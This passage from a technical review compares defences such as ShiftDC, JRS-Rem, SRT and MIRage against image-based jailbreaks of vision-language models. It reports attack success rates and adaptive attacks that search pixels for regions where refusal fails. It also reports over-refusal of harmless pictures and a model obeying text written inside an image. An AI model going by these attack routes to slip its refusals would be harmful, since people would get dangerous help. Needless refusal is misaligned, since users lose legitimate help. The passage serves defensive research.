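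The corrected state has the same score along $\hat s$ as the caption version and keeps everything else from the picture. If (4, 6) is the caption version in the example, removing the shift along the refusal line turns (6, 1) into (7.68, 3.24), which scores 7.2, the same as the caption version. Like ECSO, ShiftDC therefore depends on the caption mentioning whatever makes the picture harmful. But a detail missing from the caption harms ordinary answers less than it does with ECSO, because the model still has the picture.

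Zou and colleagues support this design with measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. Using the middle layers, a simple classifier told safe from unsafe text prompts with about 90% accuracy, but accuracy was only about 65% on prompts with pictures. The text classifier labelled about 70% of unsafe inputs with pictures as safe. Attacks worked more often when the image shift pointed more closely in the "safe" direction. The cosine between the two was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones.

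ShiftDC cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on FigStep from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench pictures with the harmful phrase written in them, the average over 13 categories fell less, from 70.5% to 43.6%. In the eight categories that Zou and colleagues list, which include illegal activity and fraud, the rate fell to between 7% and 18%. If the average weights all categories equally, the other five must still average about 97%. By the same calculation, those five average about 92% for text alone, so the language backbone had almost no refusal there for ShiftDC to restore.

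ShiftDC left scores on general tests almost unchanged. LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet score, for example, went from 30.5 to 30.4. The main drawback is that responses take longer, because the model has to write a caption and then process the text version before it answers.

*VLM-Guard* (2025) also takes a safety direction from text, in this case from the aligned language model inside the vision-language model. It then projects the vision-language model's hidden states into the space at right angles to that direction. In formula form this is

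$$h' = h - \langle h, \hat s \rangle\, \hat s$$

It reports better safety in three settings with malicious instructions. The operation resembles the one Arditi and colleagues used to stop models from refusing, which also erased a direction completely. Erasing a direction sets an input's score to zero whichever way the direction points, so it can raise refusal only for inputs whose score was on the compliant side of zero, and it would lower refusal for the others. ShiftDC avoids this problem by restoring the caption's score.

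### The jailbreak-related shift

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, take their direction from harmful inputs that include pictures. They average the hidden states of inputs that got a harmful answer and subtract the average for inputs that the model refused. With $d$ for this jailbreak direction, scaled to length 1, the jailbreak-related shift is the part of the image shift that lies along it:

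$$s(x) = \langle \Delta h(x), d \rangle$$

The JRS-Rem defence subtracts $s(x)\,d$ from the last token at every layer where $s(x)$ is more than 20% of the shift's length. This threshold leaves most harmless inputs unchanged, because their shift has almost no component along $d$. Computing $d$ takes only 50 successful attacks and 50 refusals, but it requires pictures and harmful answers. JRS-Rem relies less on text safety data than any of the other methods.

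Wei and colleagues disagree with Zou and colleagues about why refusal fails. They argue that models recognise the harm and answer anyway, and they show that harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs form three separate groups in the hidden states. The disagreement may come from the data. Wei and colleagues mostly study openly harmful typed requests, which a model can recognise as harmful without looking at the picture, while many of Zou and colleagues' inputs carry the harm in the picture. Wei and colleagues also point out that jailbroken answers often contain safety warnings, but their list of warning phrases includes "it is important to note", which is weak evidence that a model has recognised anything dangerous.

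The earlier methods were retested on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three number columns give the success rates, in per cent, of attacks using pictures that include harmful words, and the rest give scores on general tests. ECSO ran without its self-check, so the model always replaced the picture with a description.

| Method | HADES, harmful request | MM-SafetyBench, harmful request | HADES, harmless request | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
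|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 84.9 | 81.4 | 67.0 | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| CMRM | 74.5 | 48.7 | 52.6 | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9 | 45.7 | 60.4 | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| ECSO | 31.6 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4 | 11.7 | 35.3 | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

CMRM does far worse in this retest than in its own paper. The MME benchmark has two yes-or-no questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and a maximum score of 2,800. A model that always said "yes" would score 700, because it would get half the questions right but never both questions about a picture. With CMRM, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 679.8, ShareGPT4V 701.5 and InternVL-Chat-19B 639.7, so the models had effectively stopped answering questions about pictures.

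The way CMRM was retested may partly explain that result. Wei and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, and Liu and colleagues had warned that the best correction strength varies between models. Still, the result shows that subtracting a blank picture's effect at every layer can do serious damage, and that the original utility tests were poorly suited to detecting it.

JRS-Rem has the best figures in nearly every column, but it works less well when the harm is only in the picture, and 35.3% of the HADES attacks still succeed. The general tests also contain few requests that merely sound dangerous, which a model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

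Wei and colleagues also checked that the direction matters. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left attack success on HADES at 84.2%, compared with 84.9% when nothing was removed. Pushing refused inputs along the jailbreak direction made the model answer up to 80.1% of them, while pushing them in random directions made it answer at most 1.6%.

JRS-Rem has less to correct in newer models. On HADES inputs with harmful typed requests, it reduced the rate of harmful answers from 2.4% to 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 14.9% to 2.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

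### A comparison on five models

The researchers who developed each of these methods mostly tested it against rival methods that they had implemented themselves. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the underlying directions under equal conditions. They tested an early, a middle and a late layer in each of five models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B), giving 15 combinations of model and layer.

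They kept only harmful prompts that the model refused without a picture, and then attached attack images from four test sets. They tried five ways of bringing refusal back:

- subtracting the average image shift, computed with harmless pictures;
- subtracting a refusal direction computed from refused and answered text prompts, which they call "CMRM-like";
- subtracting the difference between the average shift for attack images and the average shift for harmless pictures, which they call "ShiftDC-like";
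- telling the model to ignore the image;
- subtracting a random direction, as a control.

Every subtraction from a given prompt is as large as the shift that a harmless picture causes in it. Otherwise, a direction could look better just because the researchers had subtracted more along it.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 15.9% (10 of 63 prompts). Subtracting the average image shift at layer 16 raised it to 61.9% (39 of 63), while subtracting the random direction left it at 15.9%. Removing the image shift restored more refusals than removing the random direction, by more than the margin of error, in 13 of the 15 combinations tested, or 11 after correcting for multiple tests. In all five models, the gains were smallest in the early layers and largest in the late ones.

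The random control makes this convincing evidence that the image shift is related to refusal. The two remaining combinations, both in early layers, also had small gains. These results don't show that subtracting the image shift is the best defence.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent from the run that compared all five options, using the late layer of each model and the more emphatic of two instructions to ignore the image:

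| Model | Attack image, untreated | Image shift | "CMRM-like" | "ShiftDC-like" | Instruction to ignore the image | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
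| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 23.4 |

The "ShiftDC-like" direction produced the most refusals in three models, and the written instruction produced the most in the other two. Surprisingly, the models didn't really follow the instruction, since they answered multiple-choice questions about pictures far more accurately when given the instruction than when the picture was missing.

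Yin and colleagues still favour subtracting the image shift for Pixtral and for developers who can't accept any loss of ability, because it barely lowered accuracy on those questions. The evidence for that advantage is weak. The instruction lowered Pixtral's accuracy by about four points on 98 questions about Chinese culture but didn't lower it on 190 general questions in English. Subtracting the image shift at the middle layer lowered Pixtral's accuracy on the English questions by 2.6 points.

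The accuracy figures also probably contain an error. The scores for the image shift and the "CMRM-like" direction are identical in all 15 combinations, on both sets of questions. Two different vectors are very unlikely to produce 30 identical scores, so one column probably repeats the other. If so, we don't know how much one of the two reduces accuracy.

### Does a direction carry over to another model?

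Yin and colleagues also applied the image shift from one model to another. This requires both models to have hidden states of the same length, so they could test only one pair, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B. The two models' shifts were almost at right angles, with a cosine of at most 0.038, and neither shift restored refusal in the other model. With LLaVA's shift, Pixtral refused less often than when untreated at all three layers, though each test had only 20 prompts.

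This result isn't surprising, because nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same position in a vector for the same thing, even when their vectors are equally long. Two random vectors with this many entries have an average absolute cosine of about 0.011. A developer would have to compute a new direction for each model, but Yin and colleagues report that this takes minutes on one graphics card and needs only harmless pictures.

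### Were these CMRM and ShiftDC?

We can learn little about CMRM or ShiftDC from this comparison, because the directions named after them aren't the ones those methods use. Yin and colleagues describe CMRM as using a refusal direction from refused and answered text prompts, but Liu and colleagues compute CMRM's vector from the same prompt with and without a blank picture. The image shift, which Yin and colleagues present as a separate idea, is therefore the closest candidate to CMRM. The image shift's good results support CMRM's approach, and the poorer results of the "CMRM-like" direction aren't evidence against it.

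The "ShiftDC-like" direction used by Yin and colleagues also differs from the original. Zou and colleagues take their safety direction from safe and unsafe text, compare each picture with its caption, and choose the size of the correction for each input. Yin and colleagues take a direction from attack images and remove an amount set by harmless images.

Yin and colleagues leave out *VLM-Guard*, which they describe as using a trained discriminator, because its researchers released neither the discriminator's weights nor its training data. That description doesn't match *VLM-Guard*'s own account, in which the direction comes from the aligned language model.

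### Same direction, different distance?

Yin and colleagues found that harmless and harmful pictures move a prompt in nearly the same direction. In layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average shifts for the two kinds of picture had a cosine of 0.949, and at least 0.75 in every combination. Every prompt moved in broadly the average direction. They conclude that the direction reflects the presence of a picture, and that a harmful picture differs mainly in how far it moves the prompt.

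There is good evidence that pictures have a shared effect, which fits what D'Incà and colleagues found when they averaged the hidden states of coloured images. The evidence for the claim about distance is much weaker. If that claim were right, a prompt's position along the shared direction should separate harmless pictures from attack images. When Yin and colleagues tested this, the average AUROC was only 0.66, and in two combinations it was worse than chance. A classifier that used the whole hidden state reached 0.988 and did about as well after they removed the shared direction, so most of what distinguishes attack images lies outside that direction.

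In Chen and colleagues' control, an unrelated image did not weaken GPT-4o's refusals. This is a further problem for the idea that every image pushes a model towards answering.

The unrelated image may have moved the prompt in the same direction but not far enough to stop the refusal. That would be consistent with Yin and colleagues' account, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it because GPT-4o's hidden states aren't public. The overlap in distance makes this explanation less convincing, since some unrelated images should then have moved a prompt as far as some attack images do.

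A difference between models is a more plausible explanation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a blank image undid most refusals. In most of the newer models that Li and colleagues tested, a safe photograph barely changed how often they refused harmful typed requests. Evidently, an image can move a hidden state a long way without stopping refusal, as long as the model has also learned to refuse from the new position.

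### Do pictures move a prompt towards refusal or away from it?

The studies appear to contradict each other about the direction of this shift. D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures lie towards refusal, which is why steering made their models refuse landscapes. Yin and colleagues say that pictures move prompts towards compliance. Zou and colleagues agree with Yin, having found that images shift prompts towards the "safe" side.

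To compare these findings, we need to know which way each direction points. D'Incà and colleagues subtract answered prompts from refused ones, so a positive score means refusal. Zou and colleagues subtract unsafe prompts from safe ones, so a positive score points away from refusal. Yin and colleagues define the image shift as the state with a picture minus the state without it. They report that its cosine with their text refusal direction is positive in all 15 combinations, averaging 0.35, but they don't state the order of subtraction for the refusal direction.

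If they subtracted answered prompts from refused ones, as Arditi and colleagues did, a positive cosine would mean that pictures move prompts towards *refusal*. Their own results make that unlikely. They subtracted this direction from the hidden states, and refusal rose by 17 points on average and didn't fall in any combination. Subtracting a vector that points towards refusal should have lowered it. The vector therefore most likely points from refused prompts to answered ones, and pictures do move these prompts towards compliance. (Subtracting it also undoes part of the image shift, which could raise refusal by some other route, so this isn't certain.)

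Even then, the findings needn't conflict, because the studies start from different points. Yin and colleagues measure how a picture moves text prompts that the model refuses, which already lie far towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues measure where a picture with a harmless captioning request ends up. In the invented model, a picture could lower a refused request from 7.2 to 4.4 and raise "Describe this picture" from 2.8 to 4.4.

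Zhang and colleagues' results on video fit this explanation, since harmful videos scored between harmless and harmful text in most of their models. But it is still a guess, because Yin and colleagues and D'Incà and colleagues took these measurements in different models, and pictures may affect those models differently. To settle the question, one could attach the same picture to both refused and answered prompts in one model and score all of them along one direction.

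### How much refusal came back?

The 46-point gain in layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B is the largest of several estimates for the same model and layer. In the run that compared all five options, subtracting the image shift raised refusal from 15.9% to 34.9%, a gain of 19 points. In a test of different strengths on 40 prompts, refusal reached 32.5%. Yin and colleagues attribute the 34.9% to the comparison run also including prompts they had used to compute the direction, but that should have raised the figure, if anything.

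The strength test also suggests that subtraction does more than return a prompt to where it was. At $\alpha = 1$, the method subtracts about as much as a harmless picture added. Yin and colleagues say that the gain levels off there, but in their figures the refusal rate keeps rising, to 57.5% at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 72.5% at $\alpha = 2$.

The scoring method matters even more. Yin and colleagues used phrase matching, and only on the first step of the answer. When they checked the results by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct label the answers as refusals or compliance, the average gain from subtracting the image shift fell from 41 points to 8.

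The gain shrank because, by the judge's labels, the models were already refusing 81% to 95% of the attacks, compared with 11% to 32% by phrase matching. The two methods gave the same label only 43% of the time. If the judge is right, the images had done little to weaken refusal in the first place. That is hard to believe for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of VLSafe requests when Liu and colleagues tested it with the same judge model. But phrase matching at the first step probably misses many refusals. The image shift beat the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations with either method, so the effect seems real, but its size is very uncertain.

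Yin and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew the direction could try to design an image that gets the model to comply while barely shifting the prompt in that direction.

Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem against an attacker who had full access to the model, the jailbreak direction and the threshold, and who optimised a patch covering the top quarter of the picture. Without the defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 79% of 100 harmful requests. With JRS-Rem, it complied with 12% when the attacker ignored the defence and at most 14% when the attacker tried to evade it. Two of the three attacks designed to evade the defence did no better than the one that ignored it, which suggests the optimisation wasn't working well. The attacker also had to use the same patch for all 100 requests, and a patch made for each request would be a harder test.

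## Which image inputs does safety taken from text still get wrong?

Methods such as TGA, MARS and ShiftDC try to make a model refuse a picture as it would refuse the same content in words. They have little harmful content to act on when the picture and the typed request are dangerous only together. In 2026 tests, four open models gave unsafe answers to between 47% and 70% of such inputs. Text-derived safety also does badly when the danger is spread over several pictures, and it can't protect against every image an attacker could compute. Some models make the opposite mistake and refuse a harmless request because of text in a picture.

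### A harmless picture with harmless words

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of images and text that are harmful only in combination. Its main part has 167 hand-written cases in nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and religion. In one case, a user asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", but the picture suggests the friend may not be able to use both.

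The safety filters built into the GPT-4V and Gemini services rated about 95% of the SIUO inputs as safe, which confirms that the parts look innocent. Human judges rated the answers of 15 models. GPT-4V did best, with 53.29% safe answers, and 13 models scored below 50%.

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran SIUO on newer open models. They also used the part of another benchmark, HoliSafe, where picture and text are both safe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in per cent, for the untreated models, for ShiftDC and for their own method, SRT:

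| Model | SIUO, untreated | SIUO, ShiftDC | SIUO, SRT | HoliSafe, untreated | HoliSafe, ShiftDC | HoliSafe, SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.70 | 42.51 | 19.76 | 56.68 | 86.49 | 19.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.86 | 57.48 | 23.35 | 82.17 | 80.51 | 21.58 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.67 | 68.86 | 41.31 | 79.52 | 81.47 | 13.37 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.05 | 69.46 | 31.13 | 91.08 | 92.20 | 21.86 |

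A larger model isn't reliably safer here. Qwen3-VL-32B gave unsafe answers to 54.49% of SIUO, more than the 8-billion-parameter version.

ShiftDC gives an input the safety score it would have if a caption replaced the picture. When the caption and the question are both harmless, that score gives the model no reason to refuse. If the picture had made refusal more likely, ShiftDC would also remove that effect, which may be why Qwen3-VL-8B got so much worse on HoliSafe.

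SRT starts from harmful text too, but it also uses pictures. Xiao and colleagues average the hidden states of harmful typed requests that the model refuses, and subtract the average for risky image-text pairs that it answers:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful text}} - \mu_{\text{risky pairs}}$$

Adding $v$ moves a risky pair towards the state of a refused text. SRT uses the layer where this raises refusal of risky pairs much more than refusal of ordinary picture questions, then trains $v$ further so that it barely affects the ordinary questions. The training used 300 pairs from VLSBench, where the harm is in the picture, so SRT's results aren't evidence that text alone would be enough.

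The gains don't come only from extra refusals. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.18% to 69.88%. Its MME score, a measure of general ability, barely changed, going from 2390 to 2389. Its MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 64.4 to 65.0, but that is weak evidence that its general ability survived, because Xiao and colleagues used all 217 MM-Vet questions as the ordinary examples in training.

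### Did the model miss the danger or ignore it?

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers that Qwen3-VL-8B gave, half on SIUO and half on VLSBench. In 37% of them, the model seemed not to have noticed the risky part of the picture, as with the piano duet. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky part without treating it as a risk. In one SIUO case, it wrote an excited post for someone planning to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours.

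The 37% may be too high, because a model can detect a danger and leave it out of its reply. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) reports an example in two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B. When told to judge safety, both gave a higher risk score to a photographer's view from a railway track than to a view from above the rail yard. When asked only for camera settings to photograph trains, both explained shutter speeds without mentioning the track.

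Separate safety filters also often miss harmful combinations of image and text. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested three models as filters. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Omni caught 29% and 32% of the SIUO cases, and GPT-4o-mini caught 55%. On VLSBench, the same filters caught 61%, 47% and 87%.

Moving part of a request into a picture sometimes makes answers less useful rather than more harmful. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared full text prompts with versions where a picture replaced a key word. For the open models, the rate of harmful answers hardly changed, but more of the answers became short and useless, which a benchmark that counts only harmful answers would miss. For one question that signalled suicidal thoughts, every open model answered the text version well but gave an empty reply when a picture replaced the key word.

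### Three methods and a bowl of raisins

A user might photograph a bowl of raisins and ask, "How many of these can my dog have as a treat?" Raisins can poison dogs, so the right answer is none. An accurate caption of the photograph would be harmless, and any dog owner might ask the question.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* lists integration, knowledge and reasoning as the abilities such cases require. Here the model must connect "these" with the raisins, know that raisins are poisonous to dogs, and foresee that the owner will act on whatever number it gives.

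**Textual unlearning** would probably not change the model's answer. It makes harmful answers to harmful questions less likely, but "a small handful is fine" would be a good answer if the bowl held carrots, so no text training could sensibly make those words unlikely in general. Because the question looks ordinary, the part of the training that preserves ordinary behaviour would also push the model to keep its original answer. If the original model already warned about raisins, it should still do so after the training.

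Hidden-state alignment, as in TGA, could help with the first step by bringing the picture's hidden states closer to those for "a bowl of raisins". If the backbone would give a warning after reading those words with the question, the full model might now give it too. But the caption contains nothing that the backbone has learned to refuse, so there is no refusal to transfer to the image.

The caption's precision would also matter, since "a bowl of dried fruit" would leave out the danger. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) found this problem on 400 everyday cases. Replacing the pictures with captions didn't help InternVL2.5-8B-MPO or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and improved Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by only about 4.75%. The paper attributes this to small visual details that captions leave out.

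Steering with MARS would most likely do nothing either. In the invented model with the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), suppose the raisins and the question have the centred hidden state (−1, −0.5). The score is −1.0, so the gate stays shut and the model answers as usual. A bowl of carrots with the same question might be at (−1.1, −0.5) and score −1.06. A threshold low enough to catch the raisins would be very close to the carrots' score, and there is no reason to expect a direction computed from openly harmful prompts to separate the two. Even if the gate opened, steering would push the model towards a refusal, which wouldn't warn the owner to put the raisins away.

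A model could get this right if, before answering, it worked out what is in the bowl and what would happen to the dog. Ding and colleagues trained models to do something close to this.

### Danger spread over two pictures

Ding and colleagues built the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), in which each test input combines a neutral request with two pictures. The pictures show something openly unsafe in 1,675 "easy" cases. The other 510 cases are "hard" because each picture is harmless alone but the two together can imply harm, such as a camera and a bedroom implying secret filming.

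GPT-4o judged the answers. InternVL2.5-8B gave harmful answers to 80.12% of the easy cases and 84.51% of the hard ones, and the 78-billion-parameter version did slightly worse. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 46.21% and 65.29%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 37.31% and 39.41%. All the models date from 2024.

The MIRage training method uses 4,000 two-picture safety examples and 500 ordinary examples. In each safety example, the answer describes the pictures, identifies the harmful intent and then responds safely. After this training, InternVL2.5-8B gave harmful answers to 0.24% of the easy cases and 0.20% of the hard ones. Nearly all its replies were reasoned warnings.

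Those last figures look better than they should, because every MIS test input is harmful. A model that gave a warning whenever it saw two pictures would do just as well. Results on benchmarks built by other researchers are more informative. For InternVL2.5-8B, in per cent:

| Training | SIUO, safe answers | MSSBench, safe cases handled well | MSSBench, risky cases handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
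| None | 24.85 | 99.67 | 3.00 |
| Text only | 20.61 | 99.33 | 1.00 |
| VLGuard with reasoned answers | 64.23 | 88.33 | 35.44 |
| MIRage | 71.26 | 87.67 | 40.00 |

The text-only row is the clearest evidence that safety training in text does not fully transfer to images. The same training had made this model much safer on MM-SafetyBench, where the picture is harmful, but it did not help when the harm came from combining the picture with the text. *VLSBench* (2024) gives another reason to distrust good results from text tuning, because in many tests the typed request already reveals what is unsafe in the picture, so a model can pass by reading the text alone.

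Ding and colleagues conclude that safety tuning has to teach visual reasoning. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the text-only examples lacked both pictures and written reasoning. Text examples with reasoned answers might have done better, but the comparison didn't include any. Ding and colleagues did find that asking an untrained model to reason step by step wasn't enough to solve MIS. Including a second picture in each example seems to matter less than the reasoning. VLGuard has one picture per example, and training on it with reasoned answers came within 7 points of MIRage on SIUO and within 5 on the risky half of MSSBench.

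After MIRage, the model mishandled about one in eight safe MSSBench cases, up from one in 300 before. But its average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.47% to 61.30%, and according to the paper's abstract, MIRage improves safety "without any trade-offs" in general ability.

Barrios and Barrios found that the unsafe pictures in MSSBench's chat questions tend to be larger than the safe ones. Calling a scene unsafe whenever the picture's longest side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. Of seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. It scored 92.0% on a corrected subset where the size rule no longer works, so at least one current model can judge these scenes without the shortcut. These scores measure only whether a model labels scenes correctly as safe or unsafe, and the railway example shows that a model can judge a scene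 correctly without giving a warning. Nothing suggests that Ding and colleagues' models used picture size, but a moderate MSSBench score is weak evidence of visual reasoning.

Similar shortcuts affect attempts to find a representation of the combined picture and text inside the model. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) audited five benchmarks of this kind and found that the labels in each could be predicted from the picture or the text alone. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states distinguished safe from unsafe combinations with an AUROC of 0.958. Most of that signal remained when the researchers encoded the picture and text separately and concatenated the results, so a high probe score doesn't show that the model combined them.

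### Images that no sentence resembles

Text safety training can only shape a model's behaviour on inputs that text can produce, and images can produce many more. A typed word enters the backbone as one entry from a fixed list of vectors, 32,000 of them in LLaVA-1.5. That list has no vector a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A 336-by-336-pixel colour picture has 338,688 brightness values, and each can change in tiny steps. These changes move the image tokens gradually, through vectors that match no word.

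Image tokens can take values that no word has. In a model with two-number vectors, the words might be at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), while an image token might be at (0.3, −1.7). Later layers mix the tokens together, so text produces a much wider range of hidden states than its vocabulary suggests, but an image might still lead to states that no sentence does. Training on text directly shapes the model's behaviour only in the states that text can reach, and its behaviour elsewhere is a by-product. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weakness of vision-language models to safety training that doesn't generalise to the "expanded input embedding space" that image inputs create.

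Safety training done in text can also protect a model when it receives an image. Many newer models still refuse harmful text when it comes with a photograph, even though the photograph shifts their hidden states. But an attacker needs only one region where refusal fails, and images make such a region easier to search for because pixels, unlike words, can be changed gradually. The attacker can measure whether a tiny change to the pixels brings the model closer to complying, and keep going in that direction.

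Chakraborty and colleagues argue that textual unlearning makes harmful answers unlikely whatever the input. The low attack success rates on their two sets of image attacks fit that argument, but both attacks are older than the defence, and someone with the unlearned model's weights could compute new images against it. MARS has a different weakness, because it applies no push to an image whose centred score is below zero.

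Wei and colleagues tested JRS-Rem against an attacker who knew how it worked. But JRS-Rem takes its direction from harmful inputs that include pictures, so the test doesn't show how a text-derived method would perform against such an attacker. The published results for TGA and MARS on ready-made test sets don't show this either.

### When writing in a picture triggers a refusal

DUAL-Bench tests a harmless request, "Describe the image", on pictures of written instructions. It has 1,200 harmful instructions and a harmless version of each, with the dangerous words replaced. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the 18 models, and the share of harmful pictures that got a safe completion, a helpful description with a warning, in per cent:

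| Model | Harmless wording, refused | Harmful wording, refused | Harmful wording, safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 70.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7 | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 41.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 0.1 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Apart from Llama 4 Scout, no model refused more than 1.9% of the pictures with harmless wording. GPT-4.1 evidently distinguishes harmful from harmless wording very well, but it confuses being asked to describe an instruction with being asked to carry it out. In one example with harmless wording, it followed the instruction in the picture instead of the user's request. The researchers attribute most of Llama 4 Scout's refusals of harmless pictures to the same confusion.

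A low refusal rate isn't a success either, since GPT-5 mostly described the harmful instruction without any warning. Refusal rates are also hard to interpret because the labels overlap. Human answers, which the researchers treat as ideal, scored 100% for both refusal and safe completion. Most of the 14.5% of GPT-5-Nano's answers labeled as refusals may therefore be careful descriptions.

Refusal also changed with how the picture looked. Adding visual noise behind the same words raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. Translating the words into Chinese cut GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers from 86% to 62%.

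DUAL-Bench uses only pictures of writing, so it can't measure refusals of harmless photographs, such as the one in ten that InternVL 3.5 refused under MARS. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested real photographs with text, including borderline cases. Changing the instructions to Gemini 1.5 cut the share of borderline content it blocked from 62.4% to 10.4%, and also cut its refusal rate on clearly unsafe content from 90.8% to 53.9%.
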